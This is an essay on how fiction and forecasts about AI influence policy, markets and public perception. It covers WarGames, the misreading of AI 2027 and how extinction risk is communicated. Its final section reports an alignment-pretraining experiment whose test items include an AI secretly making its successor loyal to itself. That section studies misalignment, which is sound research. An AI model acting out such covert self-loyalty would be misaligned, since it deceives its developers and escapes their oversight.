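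This is unusually good evidence that a story influenced policy, because one can trace each step from the film to the question, the answer and the directive. But the film wasn't the only cause. Computer scientists had been warning the government about such break-ins since the 1960s, and one of them, Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, had advised the screenwriters. In the summer of 1983, a group of young hackers from Milwaukee made the news by breaking into real computers, including one at Los Alamos. The film probably had more effect on when the president paid attention than on what his experts told him. It also offered no guidance on which agency should be in charge. The directive gave the National Security Agency a large role, but Congress moved responsibility for civilian systems elsewhere in 1987.

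The evidence about AI 2027 is much weaker. Antena 3, citing The Guardian, reports that Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to it in a May 2025 interview, a month after it came out, while discussing the AI arms race between the United States and China. This suggests that the scenario reached him, but showing that it influenced him would require a decision he made differently because of it, or at least a record of his views before and after.

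It's unclear which policy AI 2027 would lead a vice president to support. The scenario can persuade one reader that the United States should agree with China to slow down, and another that it should hurry because China is only a couple of months behind. Both could truthfully say that the story made them take AI more seriously.

In February 2026 Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published a story about an economic crisis caused by AI, and a fall in the stock market followed. A story's influence is easier to study through share prices than through interviews, because traders leave a record of what they did and when. But prices also respond to other events that day. To separate the story's effect from theirs, an investigator could check whether shares in the companies that suffer in the story fell further than shares in similar companies it leaves out, and whether they began to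 fall before people had read it. Even a clear result wouldn't show that investors believed the story, because someone who thought it was nonsense might still sell if they expected other people to panic.

These cases also have the same selection problem as famous predictions, since people forget the films and essays that changed nothing.

### How a most likely year became a deadline

Influence is less welcome when it rests on a misreading. Kokotajlo and colleagues find most claims about the future frustratingly vague, so they made AI 2027 concrete, with a year in the title and a date on each part of the story. Many readers took 2027 as a firm prediction. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the team added a note to the website "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they don't know exactly when AGI will arrive, that 2027 was their most likely year, and that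 their medians were somewhat later.

When the team published later dates soon afterwards, Antena 3 opened its report by saying that the end of the world had been delayed, although the new dates were for AI that writes code by itself and for superintelligence. Only later does the article mention that 2027 was just the team's most likely guess and quote Kokotajlo's explanation that their forecasts were already later than 2027 when the scenario came out.

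The article also says that in one ending AI kills everyone by the mid-2030s, whereas in AI 2027 this happens in mid-2030. This small slip in wording moves the event by about five years, as much as some of the disagreements between professional forecasters.

By 2026 some people remembered even less of AI 2027. The Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026) described it as a manifesto, signed by many experts, which said that AI might soon destroy humanity. Five people wrote it, and they say on its first page that it is not an exhortation.

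Journalists are only partly to blame when people take "AI 2027" as a prediction. People repeat a work's title more often than any other part of it, and this one includes a year but no probability. A title like "One way AI could go" would have been clearer, though fewer people might have read the scenario.

The misreading also makes good forecasting look bad. Forecasters should change their medians when new evidence arrives, and the team has moved its dates in both directions since 2025. A person who knows only the headlines could easily mistake the team for cranks who keep changing the date of the end of the world.

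### Twenty percent, in a lengthy tweet

Alex Wennerberg makes the opposite complaint, that warnings are buried. His main example is a long post by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris about the team's November 2026 forecast. Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year problems with AI's goals would stop readers from living normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of related disasters such as a major war. Wennerberg also quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger was clear, but Wennerberg thinks he sounded as though he was passing on a fun fact.

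Wennerberg expects someone who believes AI could cause human extinction to be terrified. He says nobody doubts the sincerity of the Stop AI activists who chained themselves to OpenAI's gates, even if people think they are mad. When he asked at a book talk why campaigners against data centres had so little to do with people worried about extinction, the audience laughed. Paris Marx, who wrote the book, has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI companies' products seem more powerful than they are.

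One audience at a book talk by a critic of technology is weak evidence of what the public thinks. But Wennerberg's complaint fits the uncertainty experiments, in which vague words reduced trust more than numbers did. Shlegeris could have kept his 20% and cut most of the words around it by writing, "I think there is a one-in-five chance that within a year AI will kill you, enslave you or cause a disaster that upends your life." That sentence is no less accurate than a long post, and a reader can't miss the warning. People might still drop the number when they repeat it, as they did with AI 2027.

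He also suspects that people who write about the apocalypse enjoy it. AI 2040 includes a "Plan S", in which people stop developing AI and life goes on much as before. It gets only a few short paragraphs, while the preferred plan ends with a party on the night before superintelligence. The team considers Plan S unrealistic, which is a sensible reason to spend less time on it. But a policymaker who learns about the options from the scenario will picture the party much more clearly than Plan S, and may therefore find Plan S harder to take seriously.

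### When AI systems read the stories

Stories about AI carry a risk that stories about asteroids don't, because companies train AI systems on huge collections of text that include these stories. A system that has read thousands of accounts of treacherous machines might learn that AIs behave treacherously. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this "self-fulfilling misalignment" in *Alignment Pretraining* and tested it in a controlled experiment.

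Researchers compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained one on ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI and of sinister machines such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other. The researchers then asked each model what it would do as an AI assistant in thousands of situations, each with one good option and one bad one. In a question based on AI 2027, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to that AI.

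The models chose the bad option this often:

| Training text | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The harm from bad examples looks modest. They raised the rate of bad choices by six percentage points in situations like those in the documents and did not change it in others. Random guessing would produce the bad option half the time, so a model that chooses it 45% or 51% of the time may be mostly guessing. A model that chooses it 9% of the time clearly isn't, so the benefit of good examples is much better established than the harm of bad ones.

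Further training complicates the theory. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same additional training to turn them into assistants, as AI companies do. When they also instructed the models to behave well, the model trained on good examples chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to remove in later training. When they instead added bad examples late in the first stage of training, some of the harm lasted.

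These models were far smaller than the leading ones, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task. Tice and colleagues also had the resources to train each version only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

The results also don't show that fiction is worse than technical writing, because the filter removed discussion of AI in general, and the added documents included research papers, news articles and textbook chapters as well as science fiction and film plots. A technical report on how an AI might deceive its developers could end up in the same training data as *Terminator*. If describing the danger does harm, technical descriptions contribute to it too.

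A single scenario is also a tiny part of the total. The documents added in the main stage of training alone came to about 5 billion tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads), equivalent to 50,000 novels of about 100,000 tokens each. Removing the frightening material worked less well than adding good examples, many of which showed an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it. Adding about 500 million tokens of these examples at the very end of the first stage worked nearly as well as spreading ten times as many throughout it. AI companies can have machines write these documents, so they don't need novelists to stop writing about dangerous AI.
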